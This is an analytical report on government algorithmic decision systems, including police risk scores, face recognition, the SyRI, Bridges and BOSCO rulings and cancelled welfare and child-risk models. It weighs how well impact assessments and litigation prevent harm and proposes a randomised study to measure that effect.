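Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide which suspects could join a programme that let them avoid prosecution. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built HART with the force, using about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It had 509 decision trees and used 34 variables, most of which were about past offending. It rated suspects' risk of reoffending within two years as high, moderate or low, and those rated moderate could join the programme.

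The developers tested HART on a later year's cases, and about 63 percent of its forecasts were right. They had set it to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it because they considered missing a dangerous person the worse error. That choice is defensible, but it means some suspects lose the chance to avoid a criminal record. Two variables used postcodes, and the developers acknowledged that this could create a feedback loop if police concentrated on high-risk areas.

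HART counted someone as having reoffended only if they appeared in Durham's own records again, so offenders who were never caught were counted as not reoffending. Any similar score would share this limit. Comparing predictions with outcomes gets harder after launch, because a suspect rated high risk may be prosecuted and jailed, which changes what they do next. The force no longer uses HART.

Prisons also score people. *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry on human rights*, evidence to Parliament from the charity Prison Reform Trust, discusses the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which staff use to assess prisoners' risks and needs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), followed ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It says witnesses described harms including the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately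 affect Black and minority ethnic people.

To find out how often the scores are wrong for each group, an auditor would have to compare them with what prisoners did after release, but reconviction records depend partly on where police look. Prisons could more easily check misconduct inside because they control those records, but the records would also be affected by officers' decisions about whom to report.

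The committee wants an AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, says the deadline has passed without any commitments. But the government had announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog for police technology ten days before the deadline, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). These measures address part of the committee's concern about policing, but not its concern about prisoners.

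### Serious offenders found, and innocent people stopped

Among police systems, the case for face recognition is strongest. The Home Office says it helps to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and it can also identify missing or dead people. An officer could not search 19 million photographs by eye. Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a live camera misidentified him, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police.

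Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asks whether it is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The test results suggest that they may not have to, since at 0.85 the software still found 97 percent of the people in the database, with very few false matches. But the reversal in 2024 suggests that forces may not keep such a setting if it gives them fewer leads. In June 2026, rights groups asked the Home Office to write minimum protections into law (Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, 2026). A House of Lords committee has also called for a duty of candour on police who use AI (Scottish Legal News' *Lords*). Such a duty might have brought the laboratory's findings to the regulator sooner.

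Amnesty International's case for banning risk profiling, which Computer Weekly reported in June 2026, is stronger for scores that predict a person's crimes than for face searches. In Chicago and Los Angeles, officials kept lists of people for years without establishing that the lists reduced violence, and the records they used make it impossible to separate a person's behaviour from police attention to it. The European Union already prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but still allows software that supports an assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

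If risk scores were banned, police would still have to choose people, as benefits agencies would. The Los Angeles Inspector General worried that recommendations from officers' colleagues might not have gone through any documented check. Police who stop using a risk score would therefore still need written criteria, a way for people to challenge their selection, and a record of what officers did as a result.

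## What have courts decided about missing or poor assessments?

Claimants usually argue that a decision system is unlawful, rather than asking a judge to assess the quality of its impact assessment. The assessment, or the lack of one, becomes part of the evidence. Courts in the Netherlands, Britain and Spain have issued detailed rulings in such cases, and the public body lost each time.

### SyRI: a risk model the judges could not check

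SyRI was a Dutch system that linked the records of several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights, the government ran pilots for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. In 2014 parliament approved a law for the system with hardly any debate, although the data protection authority had criticised it harshly.

According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law let bodies such as a city council, the tax service and a benefits agency jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, housing, education, debts and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through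 a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign and selected everyone above a threshold. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then saw the names and decided whom to report. A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

A group of civil society organisations sued the government in March 2018, and the largest trade union federation joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows interference only if it is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. The judges accepted much of the government's case, including that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need. They did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although a FRAIA team would have had to ask for that proof.

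The law failed on the final question, whether it struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The government said SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, but it refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore could not check the government's description. People who had been reported could not contest the reasons, and outsiders could not establish whether the model discriminated. Discrimination was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would associate fraud with poverty or a migration background.

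The judges found that nobody could tell whether SyRI's harms outweighed its benefits, and that the law had too few safeguards to make up for this. An independent review before each project might have helped, but each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The government had carried out one DPIA for the law as a whole and argued that it did not need another for each project, which the GDPR allows in some cases. But that DPIA predated the GDPR, and the judges did not accept that it was enough without a better explanation, given how intrusive SyRI was and that there had been only five projects since the law passed. They treated the missing DPIAs as one more weakness in the safeguards and did not decide whether the government had broken the GDPR. The judgment therefore doesn't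 establish that a missing DPIA is enough to make a system unlawful.

Because the risk model was secret, the court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. The model stayed secret because the judges refused to order its release and pointed the claimants to a separate procedure in the administrative courts.

### Bridges: an assessment built on a legal mistake

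Edward Bridges walked past South Wales Police's live face recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. In the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the rights group Liberty, notes that one of the two occasions was a protest and that the force had used the cameras 70 times. The High Court rejected Bridges's claim in 2019. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

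The first was that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The watchlist could include anyone police wanted intelligence about. The documents described places where the force had used the cameras but did not limit where it could use them.

The DPIA failed because of the two gaps in the rules. It explained how the system worked, acknowledged that large numbers of people would pass the cameras and discussed the right to private life, and the judges rejected some of the criticisms of it. But the gaps meant it was wrong to conclude that the system would respect that right, so it could not properly assess the risks to people or the measures needed to reduce them. An assessor can learn from this to check the legal basis first, because good work on the later questions won't make up for a mistake there. The judges did not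 decide whether the DPIA should also have covered racial bias, because that criticism fell outside the ground of appeal.

### "Cart before the horse": the duty to look for bias

To meet Britain's equality duty, South Wales Police wrote an "initial" equality impact assessment in April 2017 and never followed it up. The High Court accepted this because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying this put "the cart before the horse" because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority find out whether there is bias.

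The judges rejected all three of the force's answers. The force said that officers checked every match before acting, but people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. It also relied on the software company's assurance that its training photographs were balanced. Finally, it said that the company had refused to release the details for commercial reasons, but the judges held that a public authority can't delegate its duty to a supplier.

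The third answer was a police officer's count. Of 290 alerts, 208 were false, and 98.5 percent of the false alerts concerned people the officer classed as white north Europeans, which leaves about three for everyone else. These figures can't be used to test for bias without the make-up of the crowd, which the force did not know because it deleted the data of people who caused no alert. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people. If 5,000 of them were not white north Europeans, their false positive rate would be 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent, compared with 0.22 percent for the rest, and the software would have favoured minorities. If only 1,000 were not white north Europeans, their rate would be 0.3 percent, compared with 0.21 percent, and the software would have disadvantaged them.

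The judges did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not claim that it was. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the central problem as who should have to test a government algorithm, the state or the person affected. The ruling requires the state to test first, which is surely right, because a passer-by has no means of running the test. The judges added that the duty also applies during a trial, and that testing may matter even more then.

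Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible because the software deleted his data almost at once. The effect on everyone else who passed the cameras was just as slight, and they held that many negligible effects did not add up to a weighty one. An HRIA team would instead count the people scanned and ask whether some of them might stay away from a protest. The judges reached their conclusion partly because the case was framed as one man's complaint about two occasions. They allowed that a challenge to a general policy might require looking at everyone affected.

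### What police did next

The only remedy was a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, which both sides had agreed was enough. The force could use the cameras again once it had better documents, and it later resumed using them. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on watchlists and locations. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the software.

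The judges had hoped that every force would check new face recognition software for bias. Police responded much more weakly to bias in searches of the national police database. Police chiefs raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then lowered it a month later.

Later litigation has also challenged police discretion. Shaun Thompson sued the Metropolitan Police over its face recognition policy after a live camera misidentified him and officers stopped him. He says the policy leaves officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The government began consulting on a new legal framework for police face recognition only in December 2025, more than five years after the judges found the existing rules too loose.

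### BOSCO: why a description of the program was not enough

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO classifies the person as eligible, ineligible or impossible to check. It gives a reason only in the last case.

Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, had helped to build an online tool to guide people through the application. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that dozens of people who had been wrongly refused then called the foundation, which asked the ministry for the program's documents and source code. It received technical documents but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the documents it has published since, including the ministry's analysis of what BOSCO should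 do and a set of use cases, which describe the system's intended uses. From the documents it received, Civio found that the program was turning down eligible people. It reported that BOSCO refused some widows and required large families to give a consent that the rules did not mention.

Only 1.1 million of about 5.5 million potential recipients were getting the discount in 2019, though the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio also blames the complicated application process, so the program's errors can't explain the whole gap.

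Two courts refused to give Civio the code, in 2021 and 2024. They accepted expert evidence that an attacker could study the code for weaknesses and gain access to data on applicants' disabilities or on victims of gender violence, and they accepted that the state owned the copyright. The Spanish Supreme Court overturned both decisions on 11 September 2025 in Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

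The judges said the security argument applies to any software, so accepting it would mean nobody could ever obtain source code, while Spain's transparency law requires a weighing of interests in each case. They noted that the government had published the code of its own Covid tracing app, and that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Copyright weighed little because it exists mainly to reward authors and investors, and the state had written the program for a public purpose and was not selling it. Civio could also sign an undertaking not to misuse the code.

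Against this, the judges weighed the effect on applicants. BOSCO decided without giving reasons, so people who were refused had little to use in a complaint. One mistake could affect everyone in the same position, and no independent authority checked such programs. The judges concluded that a description of what the program does was not enough, because only the code would show whether it followed the law.

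This reasoning is sound, though Civio had found the known errors without the code. Documents can show that officials misunderstood the rules, and code can show that programmers departed from the documents. Both are most useful for programs with fixed rules, such as BOSCO. An outsider would learn much less from the code of a statistical model like Rotterdam's without data to run it on. The judges did not decide whether Civio was right about the errors, and they said only that public bodies "may" on occasion have to provide code.

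The government still had not handed over the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*. The report lists enforcing the ruling among Civio's aims for 2026. Civio also counted more than 1,200 decisions by Spanish transparency bodies between 2015 and March 2025 that public authorities had not obeyed.

### A regulator that judged the assessment itself

The clearest ruling on the quality of a government assessment came from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO. From June 2022 the Home Office fitted GPS tags to up to 600 people who had arrived in the country by unauthorised routes and were on immigration bail, recording their location around the clock. The campaign group Privacy International complained in August 2022, and in March 2024 the ICO found that the Home Office had broken data protection law.

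The department's DPIA did not explain why continuous tracking was necessary and proportionate, and the department could not show that it had considered less intrusive ways of keeping in touch with people. It had also given too little thought to people whose journey or poor English made them more vulnerable. An HRIA also covers alternatives and affected groups. The regulator addressed these issues directly, whereas the assessment was a side issue in SyRI and Bridges.

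The trial ended in December 2023, three months before the ruling. Because the Home Office still held the location data, the ICO ordered it to improve its policies and the information it gave people, and warned it not to track anyone again on the same basis. The ICO imposed no fine, and the people who had worn the tags got nothing from the decision.

### How much can a ruling change, and when?

| Case | Challenge began | Decision | What it achieved | What it left unchanged |
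|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | March 2018 | February 2020 | The law lost its effect | The risk model stayed secret |
| Bridges | Autumn 2018 | August 2020 | A declaration that the use was unlawful | The force could resume with better rules and checks |
| BOSCO | 2018 | September 2025 | An order to hand over the code | No code by the end of 2025 |
| Migrant tagging | August 2022 | March 2024 | An order to improve policies, and a warning | The trial was already over |

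An assessor could only have advised against SyRI, and the advice would have gone to the ministry that wanted it, whereas the judges could disapply an act of parliament. Lawsuits also bring out evidence. The software company's statement about its training photographs and the officer's count of alerts existed only because Bridges had sued. In Australia, the government admitted that a Robodebt debt had no valid basis only after a claimant sued.

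All four systems were in use before anyone challenged them, so the rulings could at best shorten the harm. The rulings also depended on people knowing enough to object. Bridges could see that police were using cameras, and BOSCO's applicants knew that they had been refused. People whom SyRI reported usually didn't know, but Dutch law let organisations sue on behalf of the public. The court dismissed the claims of the two individuals who had joined them. Where the law doesn't let organisations sue in this way, a court may never review a secret system.

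A government that loses in court can also delay or avoid the effect of the ruling. In South Africa, the government's appeal suspended the order on the relief grant. Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch officials had continued neighbourhood fraud investigations using an adapted version of the SyRI method.

Many rulings concern procedure, and an authority can often comply without changing what happens to people. The Court of Appeal defended this approach by saying that good procedures tend to produce better decisions and make authorities accountable. This reasoning applies well to the bias test, which could have exposed a real fault, but less well to rewriting a policy so that the same cameras can be used in the same place again.

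### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve assessments?

Defenders of litigation reply that it mainly affects officials who are never taken to court. A lawyer who can cite Bridges has a better chance of persuading a police chief to pay for a bias test. The tests that followed in London and South Wales support this argument. The French benefits agency perhaps supports it too, since it published the code of its new model while claimants were challenging its scoring in court, though it still withheld the older code.

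A court ruling against one assessment does not always lead to better ones. The Home Secretary took part in Bridges, in which the court found a DPIA deficient in August 2020. Less than two years later, the Home Office began tagging migrants on the basis of a DPIA that the regulator rejected. The threat of litigation can also make assessments less honest. The facilitators of the Dutch FRAIA trials feared that teams would write whatever they needed to pass. A lawyer preparing for a claim also has a reason to keep doubts out of a document that a judge may read.

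These are individual cases, and they don't show what the officials would have done without the risk of being sued. They suggest that the threat of a lawsuit works better when a ruling names a specific task. After Bridges, police forces knew they had to test their software for bias, and a laboratory could do the work. Explaining why no less intrusive measure would be enough is harder, because the department may find that it should drop its plan. To sue, a claimant also has to know that the assessment exists. In the EU, public summaries of FRIAs will make this easier from December 2027, except for police and migration systems.

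## How often is a harmful system stopped before it is used?

Governments rarely announce the systems they decide not to build, so researchers can only count the cancellations that became public. In 2020 the Data Justice Lab, a British research group, looked for government decision systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61, half of which had already been in use.

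### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The researchers asked experts in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States which cancelled systems they knew of. They also searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They then examined 12 cases in depth, including SyRI, Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software, and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and justice and 12 in welfare and benefit fraud.

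| When the public body stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the system was in use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

The 18 advance bans are weak evidence that harmful systems are stopped before use. Many are bans on face recognition, mostly by American cities. A city can ban a technology without assessing any particular system, and Redden and colleagues suspect that some of the police forces had already tried face recognition through companies such as Clearview AI. Excluding the bans, public bodies stopped 12 of 43 systems, or 28 percent, before full use.

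Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge, so at least four had experienced both.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to a cancellation. The most common was doubt within government about whether the system worked (31 cases), followed by criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical media investigations (24) and legal action (19). Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to only 13. An assessor who can show that a system performs barely better than chance may therefore persuade an agency more easily than one who shows that it is unfair. But officials may also prefer to cite poor performance in public, because admitting discrimination can lead to lawsuits. The researchers relied mostly on published documents and say they often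 couldn't be certain why an agency cancelled a system.

The researchers' list of factors has no category for impact assessments. If a DPIA convinced an agency that its system was unfair or useless, they would have counted the case under one of those concerns, so their figures don't show how often assessments led agencies to stop a system.

### Later counts

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of them after deployment. Campaigns that had to go through courts or regulators took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case. The researchers chose campaigns with plenty of public documentation, so the results don't show how often campaigns succeed in general.

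The most recent count covers companies as well as governments. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned. People who work on AI described another 12 in a follow-up survey.

| Source of cases | Systems stopped | Before full use | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues: experts and public documents | 61 | 12, plus 18 bans | 31 |
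| Chappidi and Singh: incident database | 91 | 10 at the proposal or pilot stage | 77 |
| Chappidi and Singh: survey of practitioners | 12 | At least 9 | At most 3 |

In the database, where cases come mostly from news coverage, 85 percent of the systems had already been deployed. The practitioners who responded to the survey, a very small group of volunteers, mostly described projects that were cancelled earlier, usually because of technical problems, cost or a change of priorities. Few mentioned ethical concerns. Most early cancellations may therefore have nothing to do with human rights, even when they prevent a violation.

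### Gladsaxe: a regulator's refusal

Gladsaxe, a municipality outside Copenhagen, developed a points system with two other municipalities to find vulnerable children before their families reached a crisis. Alfter (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, lists some of the weights: 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment.

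Any parent could understand this model and object to it, unlike Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The Eticas Foundation describes a national uproar, with jokes about single parents who forget dentist appointments. The municipalities had to put the project on hold, but in late 2018 Gladsaxe said it had continued to work on the algorithm and had added data on children who already received special support. In 2019 the data protection authority refused permission. After this refusal and more critical press coverage, the work stopped without further explanation.

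This is one of the clearest cases of a legal check stopping a system before full use, though nobody can separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of press coverage. The authority could refuse because the municipalities needed its permission, whereas after most data protection impact assessments an organisation can go ahead without asking.

### New Zealand: the test that never happened

New Zealand's child abuse model received far more ethical scrutiny. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) reconstructs its history from documents and interviews. In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model to predict which children in families on benefits would suffer abuse or neglect by the age of five. It used 132 variables, such as a parent's criminal record and time on unemployment benefit. The team tested it on the records of 57,986 children. When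 the model compared a child who later suffered maltreatment with one who didn't, it gave the first child the higher score 76 percent of the time, where guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

The social development ministry commissioned three ethical reviews. It then commissioned three reviews of the main one, the philosopher Tim Dare's *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), and the project continued.

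In November 2014 officials sent a new minister, Anne Tolley, a plan for a two-year observational study. The model would score newborns, and researchers would later check whether those with high scores had come to harm. The study would have covered 60,000 children, according to the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. Tolley thought officials meant to withhold help from babies at high risk, wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the paper, and stopped the project. Dare replied that the children would have received the same services without the study.

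Tolley also had objections that did not depend on this misreading. The minister saw no clear route from the study to practical use, doubted that the public accepted the model, and believed that communities already knew which families needed help. Redden and colleagues present the decision as a government responding well to criticism. That seems too generous, because the cancelled study was the best chance to find out whether the model was accurate or fair. It would have worked like Amsterdam's dry run, which revealed a bias without affecting any applicant. Without the study, nobody knows whether Tolley prevented harm to families or kept some children from getting help earlier.

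Work on the idea also continued after the cancellation. Vaithianathan later helped build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. That tool helped inspire a Danish algorithm, which two municipalities tested on 208 child protection cases between November 2018 and February 2019, according to a CPH Tech Policy Brief. These tests took place while Gladsaxe was pushing for a different child-risk model.

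### Where a review was decisive

The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, software that forecasts burglaries, for four years. The state involved a data protection officer from the start and invited an independent evaluation, which informed its decision in 2019 not to adopt the software. In Los Angeles County, officials dropped a child welfare risk score after a pilot because they couldn't see how the variables affected a family's score. Redden and colleagues describe both cases. Assessors conducting an HRIA would also ask whether a system works and whether anyone can explain its results.

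FRIAs have had little chance to stop anything, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The clearest example of a decisive legal review since 2022 concerns Asta, a Danish tool that estimated how likely unemployed people were to stay out of work. It used about 50 variables, including age, gender and the need for an interpreter, according to the compliance firm ComplyCloud. Job centres relied on people's consent as the legal basis for using it. In May 2022, after a question from a political party, the national employment agency asked the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, whether this was lawful. Datatilsynet answered in *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022) that consent was not enough, because someone who depends on a job centre for income can't freely refuse it, and that the municipalities needed a basis in national law. The tool closed, but at least one municipality had been using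 it since December 2020.

The same authority had cleared a similar national tool in 2019, after parliament passed a law allowing it. The employment agency itself later closed the tool's statistical part, partly because caseworkers mostly relied on a different form and some people didn't realise that the statistical part was voluntary. The legal review had not established whether anyone needed the tool.

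People outside government can also test a proposal before launch. Johnson and colleagues describe how legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri worked with home care nurses, who filled in the state's proposed questionnaire for 1,200 patients. The group could then estimate how the new algorithm would change the patients' care. A test like this could have exposed the coding errors in Arkansas before launch.

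### Why the known cases can mislead

Suppose two countries each launch 40 harmful systems, and journalists expose half of them.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems proposed | 100 | 46 |
| Stopped before launch | 60 | 6 |
| Early cancellations that become public | 3 | 3 |
| Launched systems that journalists expose and the government stops | 20 | 20 |
| Public list of stopped systems | 23 | 23 |

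The two countries' public lists are identical, and 87 percent of the systems on them had been launched. But Country A stopped 60 percent of its harmful systems before they were used, while Country B stopped only 13 percent. We can't tell from the published counts which country is closer to the real world.

Redden and colleagues found their cases by searching news reports, so their list was more likely to include cases with critical media coverage. The press may still have been important, but 24 cases out of 61 probably overstates how often it matters across all cancellations.

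Even a complete list of cancellations wouldn't show how many harms were prevented. For example, Boston school officials used an algorithm to make bus times fairer between communities, then dropped the new schedules after parents protested. An assessment may also prevent harm without a cancellation, because officials fix the design and the system goes ahead. Chappidi and Singh excluded many suspended systems from their count because the owners had later brought them back, sometimes in another place or with one feature removed.

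### What registers add

A register could show how many systems governments considered if public bodies had to enter each one when they first planned it. Existing registers don't require this. The Dutch Algorithm Register keeps entries for some abandoned systems, including Amsterdam's Smart Check, so a researcher can find at least a few that reached a pilot. But publication is optional, and entries can be out of date, as Smart Check's is.

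Britain introduced its transparency standard in November 2021, but a charity revealed the disparities in the Universal Credit advances model through an information request, not from the official record. The EU's database of high-risk systems will also omit plans that authorities drop before use.

Registers can also help by letting people object during a trial. Johnson and colleagues found that police in Pittsburgh used a crime-forecasting model for more than a year before the public learned of it. In 2018, reporters revealed that New Zealand's immigration service had spent 18 months testing a model to predict who might overstay a visa. The service scrapped the work within months.

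### How to measure prevention

A government could measure how much harm assessments prevent if it started collecting evidence before the assessments began. It could proceed as follows:

1. List every decision system when a department first asks for money, and keep it on the list if the department drops it.
2. Store the original design, including any threshold for flagging people.
3. Give every system the assessment that the law requires, then choose half at random for a more thorough one, with an outside assessor, a dry run on old cases and meetings with affected people.
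4. A year after the planned launch, have reviewers who don't know which systems got the extra assessment check a random sample of decisions, including refusals and people nobody flagged.
5. Compare the share of projects with serious faults in the two groups.

Reviewers must also check the decisions that caseworkers make where a department cancelled its software. Otherwise a cancellation would always count as a success, even if the caseworkers made more mistakes than the software would have. Researchers could also run the stored original and final versions of a system on the same old files and count the wrong decisions that the changes avoided.

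Researchers should also record what kind of software each project uses. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found that 41 percent of the papers they sampled drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. For example, a dry run might greatly improve statistical models but add little for fixed rules, which an assessor can often check on paper.

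If 20 percent of systems normally launch with a serious fault and the extra assessment halves that share, researchers would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Dutch FRAIA trials covered 15 systems, all from volunteers. Several governments would probably have to pool their projects and make participation compulsory.

Such a study should not use the total number of people harmed as its main measure, because one system as large as Robodebt in either group could outweigh all the others.
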